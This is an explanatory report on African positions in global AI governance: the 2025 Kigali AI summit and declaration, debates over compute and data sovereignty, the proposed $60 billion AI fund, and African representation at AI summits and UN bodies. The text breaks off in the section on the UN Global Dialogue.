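# African positions on global AI governance at the 2025 Kigali AI summit

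## The summit, the declaration and who spoke for Africa

The Global AI Summit on Africa took place in Kigali, Rwanda, on 3 and 4 April 2025. It ended with the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, a short text in which 52 African states promised to build up AI skills, data, computing capacity and investment, and to bring their rules closer together. Until then, African governments had mostly taken part in global AI governance (the treaties, standards, summits and expert bodies through which states set rules for AI across borders) at meetings that richer countries had called. At the summit and in the months around it, officials, researchers and campaigners argued over who should own computing power, who should control African data, who should sit on the bodies that write the rules, and how to weigh economic development against the dangers of the most advanced systems.

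Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR) and its ministry of ICT and innovation hosted the summit with the World Economic Forum (WEF), the Swiss foundation that runs the annual Davos meeting. C4IR belongs to a WEF network of technology-policy centres. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's ICT minister, announced plans for the summit at Davos in January 2024. That August, allAfrica reported that 1,000 leaders would meet on 8 and 9 October to discuss "AI and Africa's Demographic Dividend", the economic gain that a young and growing workforce can bring. The organisers later moved the event to April 2025 and kept the theme. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) records the change of date but gives no reason for it.

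About twice as many people came as the organisers had planned for. On the summit's web page, C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025), they counted more than 2,000 delegates of at least 97 nationalities. Over 1,000 were international, so up to half may have been local. The 97 nationalities soon became "97 countries" in accounts such as CIPESA's *Why It's Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, a report from the summit by an African internet policy group, though the two are not quite the same. Participation was by invitation only, and guests registered through a link in the invitation email, according to the information sheet, C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa*.

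### What the declaration promises

The declaration is five pages long, including the French version, according to *A is for Africa embracing the AI revolution* by the South African law firm Deneys. The preamble aligns the declaration with earlier African and UN texts and mentions the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a copy from C4IR. In that copy, the guiding principles start with sovereignty, inclusivity and diversity, followed by safeguards for privacy, rights and the environment, and collaboration that builds domestic capability.

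One objective is to make Africa a global leader in "ethical, trustworthy, and inclusive AI adoption", which means using AI well. Okolo and Raji paraphrase this as leadership in AI governance, a broader claim than the signatories made.

The commitments come in seven groups:

- Talent: AI teaching at all levels, stronger PhD programmes, public AI literacy, and a scientific panel of experts from Africa and the diaspora.
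- Data: a framework for open African datasets and AI models, with common standards for security and privacy.
- Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on: "sovereign" infrastructure in every region, with affordable access for researchers and start-ups.
- Market: regional hubs for young AI companies, and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI.
- Investment: a $60 billion Africa AI Fund from public, private and philanthropic money.
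- Governance: national AI policies in line with the strategy of the African Union (AU), the organisation of 55 African states, plus a platform for sharing regulatory experience.
- Institutional cooperation: an Africa AI Council under Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African states with companies and other partners.

The declaration is not binding, although its closing lines are worded like a treaty's. The signatories are ministers and officials "duly authorized to that effect", and *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration*, an entry in the policy database Digital Policy Alert, classifies it as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement". The declaration has no ratification clause, but that does not settle the matter, because under international law a signature alone can bind a state if the parties intend it to. However, the declaration also has no date of entry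 into force and no deadlines. It assigns no state a share of the fund, creates no body to check compliance, and sets no consequence for inaction.

The declaration's wording is firmest on the commitments that signatories have least control over. They "shall ensure" the deployment of computing infrastructure, which depends on money that many of them would have to raise elsewhere, but they only "support adopting" national AI policies, which each government could do by itself. Okolo and Raji counted about 13 African countries with an AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025, all of them signatories. Roughly three quarters of the signatories therefore had neither, although this was the easiest commitment to meet.

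Partnership on AI, an American non-profit whose chief executive attended the summit, saw value in the declaration. In *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa*, it welcomed the shared commitment to specific objectives among countries at very different stages of AI use. Chinasa Okolo (2025) was more guarded in *AI is not Africa's savior*. She noted that there had been little transparency about how earlier AI declarations, including Bletchley's, were being carried out, and said the success of this one would depend on whether the signatories follow through.

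The AU had already produced most of the texts on which the declaration builds. The preamble names these:

- the AU Continental AI Strategy (2024);
- the AU Data Policy Framework;
- the AU Convention on Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection, a treaty that binds the states that have ratified it;
- Smart Africa's AI for Africa Blueprint;
- the UN's Global Digital Compact.

It also reaffirms Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development plan, and the UN Sustainable Development Goals.

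The Continental AI Strategy matters most here because the governance commitments refer to it. The AU's Executive Council endorsed it in Ghana in July 2024. It sorts the risks of AI into environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. Okolo and Raji describe it as non-binding guidance that could prepare the ground for a binding instrument. The foreword has a similar tone in the French version, *Stratégie Continentale sur l'Intelligence Artificielle*, where the AU commissioner Amani Abou-Zeid "invites" African countries to speed up the strategy's implementation. Still, every AU member has a seat on the council that endorsed the strategy, while the Kigali declaration came out of a conference, with the AU as one of 54 signatories.

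### Who signed

Reports disagree on how many countries signed the declaration. C4IR's list, as AI Expo Africa reproduced it, has 54 signatories: 52 countries, the AU and Smart Africa. The Centre for International Law in Singapore gave the same breakdown in its *Artificial Intelligence & Technology In International Law News Update* (2025). Other reports gave only the total, which is easy to mistake for a count of countries. Owili's *African countries agree on $60B AI development fund*, written for Kenya's public broadcaster, reported that 54 African countries had signed. Werner's *African Leaders Sign Landmark AI Declaration in Kigali, Pledge $60 Billion Fund* (2025) reported that all 55 AU members had endorsed the text.

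The lower figure is harder to explain. Okolo gave the number as 49 of the 55 AU members, plus the AU secretariat and Smart Africa, and repeated it in later work with Raji. Neither piece names the six states it leaves out. Perhaps an earlier version of the list was shorter. 52 is the better figure because it comes from a list of names that anyone can count, while 49 is only a total.

Three AU members are missing from the list: the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Tanzania, and the Sahrawi Republic, which claims Western Sahara. (The "Republic of the Congo" on the list is the DRC's smaller neighbour.) The list gives no reason for their absence. Tanzania does not seem to have boycotted the event, since C4IR Rwanda showed the country's education minister, Adolf Mkenda, among the speakers. The DRC's conflict with Rwanda, the host, is the obvious possible reason for its absence, but this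 is a guess. Okolo discussed how the conflict affected attendance but did not give it as the reason for the missing signature.

The list of countries is also weak evidence of who was in Kigali. Semafor's *Africa's AI ambitions take the spotlight in Rwanda* said cabinet officials from about 20 African countries were expected. PC Tech Magazine's *Africa Declaration of Artificial Intelligence Launched to Drive Continental Governance and Innovation* reported just over 20 African leaders at the launch, including ICT ministers or ministers of state from Rwanda, Togo, Ghana, Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda. The published list doesn't give the name or office of the person who signed for each country. Relations between some of the listed countries were badly strained. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had left the West African bloc ECOWAS that January, and they appear alongside neighbours that were still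 members. That is some evidence of common ground on AI, but it is also what one would expect of a text that countries could sign without giving anything up.

### Whose positions these were

The programme gives a fair idea of who spoke at the summit. Bill Gates gave remarks in the opening session, and Lerato Mataboge, the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, gave a keynote. The panellists in that session were the Rwandan and Nigerian ICT ministers, the head of the African free-trade area's secretariat, the chief executive of a banking group and a WEF director. Two heads of state, Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Faure Gnassingbé of Togo, sat on the presidential panel. The other panellists were AU Commission chair Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, Kenya's prime cabinet secretary, the head of the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecoms agency) and Strive Masiyiwa, the founder of the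 African technology group Cassava. Other sessions had speakers from Oracle, the Emirati AI company G42, the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation, and the organisers listed Sam Altman of OpenAI for remarks.

Kagame told the opening session that Africa "must not be just a market for AI but an active player", as Ochieng (2025) reported in *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* for the UN Development Programme. He was president of the host country and also chairs the board of Smart Africa, as Sugira notes in *One year later, Africa's AI drive shifts toward execution*. Smart Africa signed the declaration in its own right and will house the council that the declaration endorses. The Rwandan state also had a reputation to protect. Yorktown Solutions distributed the organisers' summit page on behalf of the Rwanda Development Board, a government agency, and filed it with the US Department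 of Justice under the rules for foreign agents. Host governments do promote their conferences, and this does not taint the declaration, but the organisers' account of "a resounding success" is partly advertising.

Reports differed slightly on whom to credit for the declaration. The New Times, in *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*, reported that Crystal Rugege, the managing director of C4IR, unveiled it. In Kenya, The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) credited Qhala, a Nairobi technology company. Both reports are compatible with PC Tech Magazine's fuller account, in which Qhala, Smart Africa and C4IR facilitated the work among some 50 countries and the Gates Foundation supported the launch. The foundation also signed an agreement with Rwanda at the summit to put $7.5 million into a hub for scaling up AI projects.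 So a company, an alliance with corporate members and a WEF-affiliated centre steered the process by which governments agreed on a common text. The governments signed the declaration and it is their position, but it reads most naturally as the view of ICT ministries and the partners they work with.

Okolo, who was on the programme, noticed that prominent funders of African AI were missing, particularly the development agencies of European and North American governments. She also saw few AU employees apart from Youssouf and Mataboge. She linked both absences to Rwanda's conflict with the DRC, where the M23 rebels, whom UN experts say Rwanda backs, had taken the cities of Goma and Bukavu early in 2025. The absences are one attendee's observation, and the link to the conflict is her inference. The programme is consistent with her account of the funders, since those listed are largely private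 foundations. The AU's thin staffing is harder to read as a snub, because Youssouf and Mataboge were the most senior officials in the relevant AU chain.

Civil society groups raised objections before the summit opened. On 31 March 2025, researchers and campaigners held a webinar called PAIRSx Africa on public participation in AI. Its convener, Kiito Shilongo, objected that the summit was invitation-only and aimed mainly at companies and regulators, as Obia reported in *Pioneering new approaches to AI through participation*. Bobina Zulfa of the group Pollicy criticised a forecast the organisers relied on heavily, that AI would add $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. Kauna Malgwi of African Content Moderators described the psychological harm to people who screen disturbing material for technology companies. Malgwi wanted these workers' non-disclosure agreements ended and a duty of care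 imposed on AI developers.

The webinar led to an open statement to African leaders and the summit's organisers and co-chairs. CIPESA drew it up with seven other organisations, including Pollicy, Mozilla and the Senegal-based group Niyel. According to CIPESA's *Making AI More Participatory and Inclusive for the Benefit of All Africans* (2025), the organisations asked for decent AI jobs, meaningful public participation in AI governance, and resources for AI development that involves the public.

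The first two demands address gaps in the declaration. Although the summit was about Africa's workforce, the declaration has a long passage on training AI practitioners but contains nothing on pay or working conditions. Under the declaration, AI should benefit all African communities, but those communities have no say in decisions. The closest provision is a line about the Africa AI Council drawing on experts from civil society, among others.

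The critics also had little claim to speak for Africa. The statement had 25 signatories by August 2025, and Mozilla is American. At least one of the critics, CIPESA, took part in two working sessions on the sidelines of the summit. The campaign group 5Rights and its partners brought 50 children together in Kigali for a separate event. In 5Rights' *Outcome Statement*, the children named limited access to AI education as one of the things that keep them out of AI governance.

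A year later the campaigners had widened their criticism from one guest list to how African institutions consult in general. The Social Science Research Council's *PAIRSx Africa 2026*, which sets out the programme for a second PAIRSx meeting planned for Lusaka in May 2026, accuses the AU and national governments of calling a process participatory when they have often already made the decision and are only asking the public to comment on it.

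## Computing power and control over data

Behind the declaration's promise of "sovereign" computing infrastructure lies an argument that runs from a shortage of machines to a loss of political influence:

1. Africa has very little compute.
2. Governments, researchers and companies without compute have to rent it from foreign firms, which answer to foreign states.
3. A government that depends on a supplier is less free to make rules for it.
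4. Ownership of compute is therefore a matter of governance as well as industrial policy.

The leading speakers at Kigali made only parts of this argument. Kagame put digital infrastructure first among three investment priorities for the practical reason that AI does not work without reliable internet and electricity, according to the text of his speech on paulkagame.rw. Mataboge, the AU commissioner, came closer to the political conclusion. She warned that AI could widen inequalities and threaten sovereignty if African priorities did not shape it, according to allAfrica's *The AI Divide*. The declaration covers compute and governance under separate headings and does not connect them.

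### How large the gap is, and why it might matter

Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centre capacity, according to *MWC25 Kigali* (2025), a note from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Its capacity per person is therefore less than one eighteenth of the world average.

CIPESA gave the same figure, "less than 1%", after the summit in April 2025. TechCabal's *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (2026) repeated it fourteen months later, crediting industry estimates. The share may not have changed, or people may still be quoting the same estimate. The figure covers every kind of data centre, including those that hold bank records and websites. AI chips are probably even more concentrated in rich countries.

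The other common figure is that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the compute it needs. The UN Development Programme's *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power* illustrates the resulting delays. A developer in a G7 country can adjust a model every 30 minutes during training, while an African developer may wait up to six days for the next attempt. In six days the G7 developer could make 288 attempts. However, the 5% figure measures access to compute, not where the compute is located. A researcher in Accra with enough credit at an American cloud company would count among the 5%, so the figure supports making compute cheaper at least as well as it supports locating it in Africa.

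The Center for Global Development's 2025 blog post *AI at the EU–AU Summit* cites Blade Nzimande of South Africa and Eliud Owalo of Kenya as warning that foreign cloud services deepen dependence. Its example of the danger is Elon Musk's remark that he could cut the Ukrainian army's access to Starlink, his satellite internet service. Rwanda has taken on some of this dependence by signing a three-year agreement with the American AI company Anthropic for tools and training in health and education. In Devex's *Is Anthropic building Rwanda’s AI future — or its dependence?*, Ayantola Alayande of the Global Center on AI Governance called the announcement "a nice way to put market capture".

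The argument depends most on its third premise, which has the least evidence. Neither Starlink nor the Rwandan agreement shows a government softening a rule to please a supplier. A state with no AI chips can still fine a company or exclude it from public contracts. The premise is most plausible for public services, since a health ministry whose clinics all run on one firm's model will hesitate to suspend that firm. Compute therefore affects governance, but mainly by limiting which rules a government can enforce without putting services it relies on at risk.

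### Sovereign compute and the Cassava project

The signatories promised to "ensure the deployment of distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" for all regions of the continent. They also promised regional data centres on a continental high-speed network, with a minimal carbon footprint. "Distributed" presumably means several sites instead of one. The text does not give the number of sites or their capacity, or define "sovereign".

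The promise is to regions, so many signatories would end up using machines in a neighbouring country. That might not satisfy them, because a data centre elsewhere in Africa is still a foreign one. *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa* (2025), by Maxwell Gomera of UNDP, gives the example of a Rwandan financial start-up that cannot reach its own customer data because the servers are in Kenya or South Africa.

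*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) defines sovereign AI as the ability to govern important AI systems under national law, with enough operational autonomy over data, compute, model adaptation and safety controls. This definition suits the project that drew the most attention at Kigali because it treats sovereignty as a matter of degree.

That project was the Cassava AI Factory, a data centre that Masiyiwa's company Cassava planned to build with chips from the American firm NVIDIA. Cassava controls the site and chose South Africa for the first deployment, in June 2025, with Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria to follow. It is less clear whether Cassava buys the chips outright or finances them another way. Either way, it needs NVIDIA for replacements and upgrades, and NVIDIA must comply with US export rules. NVIDIA also owns CUDA, the software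 through which most AI programs use its chips.

Cassava can therefore decide where data is stored and who can use the machines, while an American company and its government have a large say over the next generation of equipment. African governments have only their ordinary powers to tax and regulate the site. Masiyiwa said African businesses and researchers "don't have to look beyond Africa" for this infrastructure. They may become able to rent machines within Africa, but the machines are still made elsewhere.

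African developers at the summit still welcomed it. Darlington Akogo, who runs minoHealth AI Labs in Accra, told African Business (*Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit*, 2025) that solutions to the compute problem "have started to materialise". Progress since then is hard to measure. Cassava announced a $700 million programme in July 2025. UN Global Compact's *Unstoppable Africa 2025* (2025) reports Masiyiwa saying that September that steps were under way towards a network of AI factories. In June 2026 TechCabal was still writing about plans, though the South African site may have been running by then.

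Governments have since moved towards mixed ownership too. In May 2026, African and French leaders meeting in Nairobi called for African-led ownership of data and AI systems, and for joint investment by African and French institutions. That September, Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, returned to Kagame's distinction between markets and active players. He set out three tests of AI sovereignty for judging whether a country takes part in the AI economy or merely serves as a market for it (Whitehead 2026, *'A Market, Not a Participant'*). Cassava's project would make Africa more than a market, since an African-founded company would be selling the compute, but African states would still depend on the same chip supplier.

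### Build, rent or use smaller models

A government that has to import chips could instead rent computing power abroad. Data centres are expensive and need constant power, which much of the continent lacks. The Center for Global Development post leaves open whether African countries should pursue sovereign AI, but recommends investments that would bring benefits sooner. About 63% of Africans own a mobile phone but only 37% use the internet, so the post proposes AI services by text message and voice call. It cites an estimate that 100 exchanges with a chatbot cost $0.09 in computing and $5.32 in text-message charges. The obstacle for these users is the phone company's prices, which a new data centre would not lower.

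Voice calls would also reach the third of African adults who cannot read and write. But speech recognition gets 30–50% of words wrong in languages such as Swahili, compared with under 5% in English. Reducing these errors takes local recordings and a lot of computing power, so even the cheap option still requires some hardware.

The main objection to renting is reliability. GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* points out that only a handful of submarine cables connect Africa to the rest of the world, which slows traffic and makes disruptions worse. United Nations University's *Africa’s Artificial Intelligence Future Needs Local Roots* argues that local data centres keep systems running through cable cuts, power outages and geopolitical tensions. This is convincing for cables but less so for power, because a local data centre depends on the local grid. The argument also applies mainly to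 services that must stay up, such as hospital systems, since a researcher training a model can usually wait for a cable repair.

Smaller models are another way to work with limited computing power. In *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage One Does Not*, ICTworks imagines a Rwandan health worker using Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, on a $40 smartphone. Where resources are scarce, Syed and colleagues also prefer small language models to training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. UNDP is trying a middle option with its timbuktoo compute nodes, small sites that developers from several countries can share. According to UNDP's *Africa’s AI Moment*, these let developers work across borders without loss of national control.

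Data centres also strain electricity and water supplies. Gomera estimates that one mid-sized data centre uses as much electricity as 50,000 homes, on a continent where some 600 million people have none. In Kenya, a $1 billion geothermal data centre that Microsoft and G42 announced in 2024 is now on hold. Talks stalled over finance and power, as Kenyan officials said the original plan needed more electricity than the country could set aside for one site.

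A data centre's demand for electricity and water depends largely on its size and location. Syed and colleagues modelled a cluster of 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips, which is small by the standards of large AI companies. The computers draw 1.31 megawatts, and cooling and other overheads bring the total to as much as 2.35 megawatts. They estimate that a cluster with evaporative cooling would use 13.7 million litres of water a year in Kenya, equivalent to about 100 litres a day for each of 375 people. This estimate may be low, because it assumes 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, while the range they cite for hot climates starts at 1.8. At 1.8 litres, the total would be 20.6 million litres a year.

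Carbon emissions vary more. The same cluster would emit 1,964 tons of CO₂ a year on Kenya's grid, 1,647 on Oregon hydropower and 412 in Sweden. Renting a cluster in Oregon instead of running one in Kenya would therefore cut emissions only a little, while renting one in Sweden would cut them a good deal. South Africa and Egypt are in a worse position, because Syed and colleagues list both among the countries with high water stress and a carbon-heavy grid. Both are also on Cassava's list of sites, with South Africa first.

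Advocates of building data centres also argue that they create jobs, but the evidence for this is poor. An American development-finance investment of $300 million in Africa Data Centres created 31.3 megawatts of capacity and about 100 direct jobs, or about $3 million per job. According to UNDP, most of the labour for installing data centres in Africa comes from abroad.

These considerations favour a few shared data centres, located where power is clean and plentiful, for services that must stay online, and rented capacity for most training. The declaration's regional wording allows for this arrangement, but it would not meet the goal of "sovereign" computing if that means a data centre in every country.

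### The $60 billion fund

The Africa AI Fund was supposed to pay for infrastructure as well as companies, training and research. Nine months after the summit it was still "largely on paper", according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). The gaps in the declaration had not been filled, and governments, development banks and private investors had not agreed how much each would contribute.

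Officials had disagreed early on about the fund's prospects. In May 2025 a Senegalese official expected nothing concrete before the next AU summit and blamed a lack of transparency about how the fund would be governed. A Moroccan representative was more hopeful, saying the fund had at least been costed. If it was, the declaration doesn't include the costing, only the total.

There is no sign since January 2026 that the fund has a manager, has received a first contribution or has spent any money. On 1 December 2026 Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched a network of experts to support the Africa AI Council's working groups, one of which covers investment. Africapreneurs' report of the launch, *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026), does not mention the fund.

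Two other funding plans with similar names are separate from the Kigali fund and don't count as progress on it. The African Development Bank and UNDP launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026 and were still moving it "from launch to delivery" in October (UNDP, 2026). They plan to start in five countries and "orchestrate" $1 billion a year for ten years, which seems to mean steering other people's capital, since they also invited governments, investors and philanthropies to join. In November the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed a separate $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion plan, according to *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026).

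The $60 billion fund would amount to about $40 for each African. It is smaller than the continent's yearly shortfall in infrastructure finance, which News Ghana puts at $68–100 billion. The largest technology companies were set to spend more than $320 billion on AI models and data centres in 2025, according to the Center for Global Development post. At that rate, they would spend $60 billion in less than ten weeks. Even if fully financed, the fund would not let Africa match these companies, but it could pay for a lot of shared computing for universities and start-ups. It would be more than 80 times the size of Cassava's programme.

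It is doubtful that the Kigali fund will be fully financed. More than 20 African countries are in debt distress or at high risk of it, so governments have little to contribute. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), an Oxford white paper that compares nine global funds, finds that private capital becomes more prominent once projects are mature. It also recommends independent review bodies protected from politics. The Kigali fund has no such body, which gives donors little reason to contribute early.

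### Three meanings of data sovereignty

Computing power determines where data can be processed. Who may use the data and who profits from it are separate questions, but the phrase "data sovereignty" covers all three. The declaration does not use the phrase and refers more vaguely to safeguarding African data. Qhala, the Kenyan company that helped prepare the declaration, used the phrase in a statement reported in ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*.

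Suppose a Rwandan hospital lets a foreign company train a diagnostic model on its patient records. Data sovereignty could then require any of the following:

- Storage at home: the records stay on servers in Rwanda. This protects them from a cable cut, but the company can still train on them remotely and take the finished model away.
- Legal control: Rwandan law decides who may use the records and for what, wherever they are. A regulator could forbid their use for advertising, for example. The difficulty is enforcement once a copy is abroad.
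- A share of the gains: the hospital or the state gets something for the records, such as a fee, free use of the model or part-ownership of its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Both of the other conditions could hold without this one.

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. ICTworks objects that even a small model on a health worker's phone is the wrong design if the data still leaves the country and the vendor still owns the weights. A local data centre would address where the data is stored, but not who controls it or who gains from the model.

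UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* reports that Crane AI Labs, an African language-technology company, processed data in Luganda, a Ugandan language, on the European supercomputer Leonardo. This fails a strict requirement to store data at home. But if the company keeps the resulting model, more of the gain may stay in Africa than if a foreign firm had trained its own model in a Kampala data centre. African-language data is also scarce, which should give its owners some bargaining power. GSMA reports that fewer than 0.1% of online resources are in African languages, against 53% in English.

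Advocates of keeping data at home tend not to mention that this could make foreign AI systems work less well for Africans. A speaker quoted by KT Press, a Rwandan news site, warned that systems "trained on foreign data may misdiagnose patients". This is as much a reason to let foreign developers train on African data as to build African systems, since Africans will keep using foreign systems for years. Youssouf, the AU Commission chair, seemed to accept this at Kigali. According to CIPESA, he wanted Africa's datasets to support African innovation and also to "power global AI models".

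The declaration's signatories promise open African datasets and open AI models, in fields that include healthcare, and frameworks for data to flow across borders. They also promise to safeguard African data in ways that lead to "equitable benefits". But anyone may normally download an open dataset, including foreign companies that owe nothing in return. The declaration's commitment to common formats would make downloading easier. The signatories could reconcile openness with protection by opening crop and climate data while restricting patient records, or by attaching conditions to commercial use, but the text does neither. It also leaves unclear whether data should flow only between African states or to the whole world. Amutorine writes in *Reflections from Kigali* that the question that stayed with her from the summit was whether others see Africa as a partner or "just a market for data".

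For the details, the signatories refer to the AU Data Policy Framework, national data protection laws and "global best practices", but they don't say which prevails in a conflict. Under the 2022 framework, data should cross borders as freely as possible, while states protect rights and share the benefits fairly. It therefore puts legal control of data ahead of storage at home. But the framework is guidance for national laws, and a general aim of fair sharing doesn't settle what a foreign company owes for a set of Luganda recordings. For now, that depends on national law and the contract the owner of the recordings can negotiate.

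## Seats in the bodies that set AI rules

No international rule covers what a foreign company owes for African data. If governments ever agree on one, they will probably do so at meetings outside Africa, and African researchers and campaigners complain that the continent has too little say in those meetings. Having a say can mean being invited, signing the resulting text, or changing its wording. Signatures are easy to count from the official lists, but influence over the wording is harder to judge because drafts are seldom public.

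### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among the 28 at the first AI safety summit, held in England in November 2023 (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The 30 invited nations, the UN and the EU also nominated the members of the advisory panel for the international scientific report on AI safety (UK government, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, 2024). Most African governments therefore had no nominee.

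Nigeria's digital economy minister, Bosun Tijani, told the Bletchley summit that AI offered a "historical opportunity" for global development but had to be safe, ethical and inclusive, according to Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'*. The declaration welcomes "development-orientated approaches" that help poorer countries build AI capacity. But Brazil, India and Indonesia also attended, so the passage can't simply be credited to the African delegations.

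The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two texts. On the first day, leaders of ten countries, none of them African, and the EU issued a declaration (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They said they would look for "actionable items" to carry out the priorities discussed on the first day, so African ministers were helping to implement an agenda that no African leader had signed.

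Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa and the AU Commission signed the statement from the February 2025 summit in Paris (AI Action Summit, 2025). The signatories acknowledged the AU's Continental AI Strategy alongside the work of the OECD and the G7, and said they looked forward to the Kigali summit. The French presidency's copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) also lists Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria among the nine founding members of a platform for public-interest AI. The text takes account of African work, but this does not prove that African officials drafted any of it.

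In 2026, 12 African states endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. The counts below exclude international organisations.

| Text | African countries | All countries | African share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 3 | 28 | 11% |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
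| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 3 | 27 | 11% |
| Paris, 2025 | 7 | 58 | 12% |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 12 | 90 | 13% |

Africa has 18% of the world's people and 28% of the UN's member states, so it is under-represented by either measure. The number of African signatories has quadrupled since the Bletchley summit, but the total number of signatories has grown almost as fast. Only Kenya and Rwanda signed at all four summits.

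Lillian Nalwoga of CIPESA thought African influence at New Delhi was weak. By her count, Mauritius and Seychelles were the only African countries to send heads of state, while Egypt, Kenya, Rwanda and Togo sent ministers. She wrote that African voices were largely missing from the high-level sessions, although the organisers had promised cooperation among countries of the Global South. Rwanda did co-chair the working group on human capital, which gave it a larger role than signing the declaration would have. The declaration's passage on human capital takes note of voluntary principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development.

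Nalwoga also called the African endorsement of the declaration lukewarm, and suggested that the organisers had consulted too little or that the agenda did not fit African priorities. She counted 11 African endorsers, but there were 12. Neither explanation accounts well for the absences. Nigeria had signed at the three earlier summits, South Africa had signed in Paris, and Togo sent a minister to New Delhi, yet none of the three endorsed the declaration. It mostly takes note of voluntary schemes, and the United States, China and Russia all endorsed it. Some governments may not have got round to signing because so little was at stake.

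The Kigali signatories acknowledged the earlier summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. In the preamble that AI Expo Africa reproduced, they have "regard to the foundational outcomes" of all three. "Having regard to" is weaker than endorsing, but calling the outcomes "foundational" is generous, especially as 45 of the 52 states had not signed any of the three summits' texts.

### Why the UN appeals to African governments

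African governments don't need an invitation to take part in the UN, where they hold 54 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly. Most also belong to the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that often speaks jointly with China. Kihaki's *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules*, published in the Kenyan newspaper *The Standard*, reported that African leaders were increasingly taking their digital agenda to the UN. In January 2026 the Group of 77 (2026) welcomed the placement of a new forum on AI governance "within the United Nations".

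The General Assembly had created that forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, by consensus in August 2025. The same resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which, like the Dialogue, cannot make rules. The panel assesses research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military field and reports to the Dialogue each year.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for panel members in autumn 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose the panel's 40 members for their expertise, while also considering the balance of regions, sexes, disciplines and levels of development. No more than two could come from any one country. The General Assembly then appointed them for three years from 12 February 2026.

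Eight of the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are African nationals, by a count of the United Nations' *Panel Members*. They come from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. Their 20% share of the panel is slightly more than Africa's share of world population and well above its share of signatures at any of the summits. African candidates did better under the panel's open call, which balanced seats by region, than African governments had under the summits' guest lists.

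These eight panel members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent governments. Four hold posts at universities in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States, and a fifth runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Members who work abroad can still know African conditions well. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. He told AI4D (2026), a network of African research laboratories, that he would press for assessments centred on "the lived realities of developing countries". Joyce Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda hoped to bring the panel evidence from the Global South.

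The appointments also showed the UN's main drawback. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The appointments passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Tunisia was the only African state to do so.

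Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China. China backed the panel and wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in its work, which suits African governments. Without American support, though, a UN majority has little power over most of the companies that African governments want to influence. These governments can work through forums where they have votes or forums where the leading AI powers are more willing to make commitments, and so far they have used both.

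### What Africans asked of the Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states. All 193 were entitled to attend, but 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers took part.

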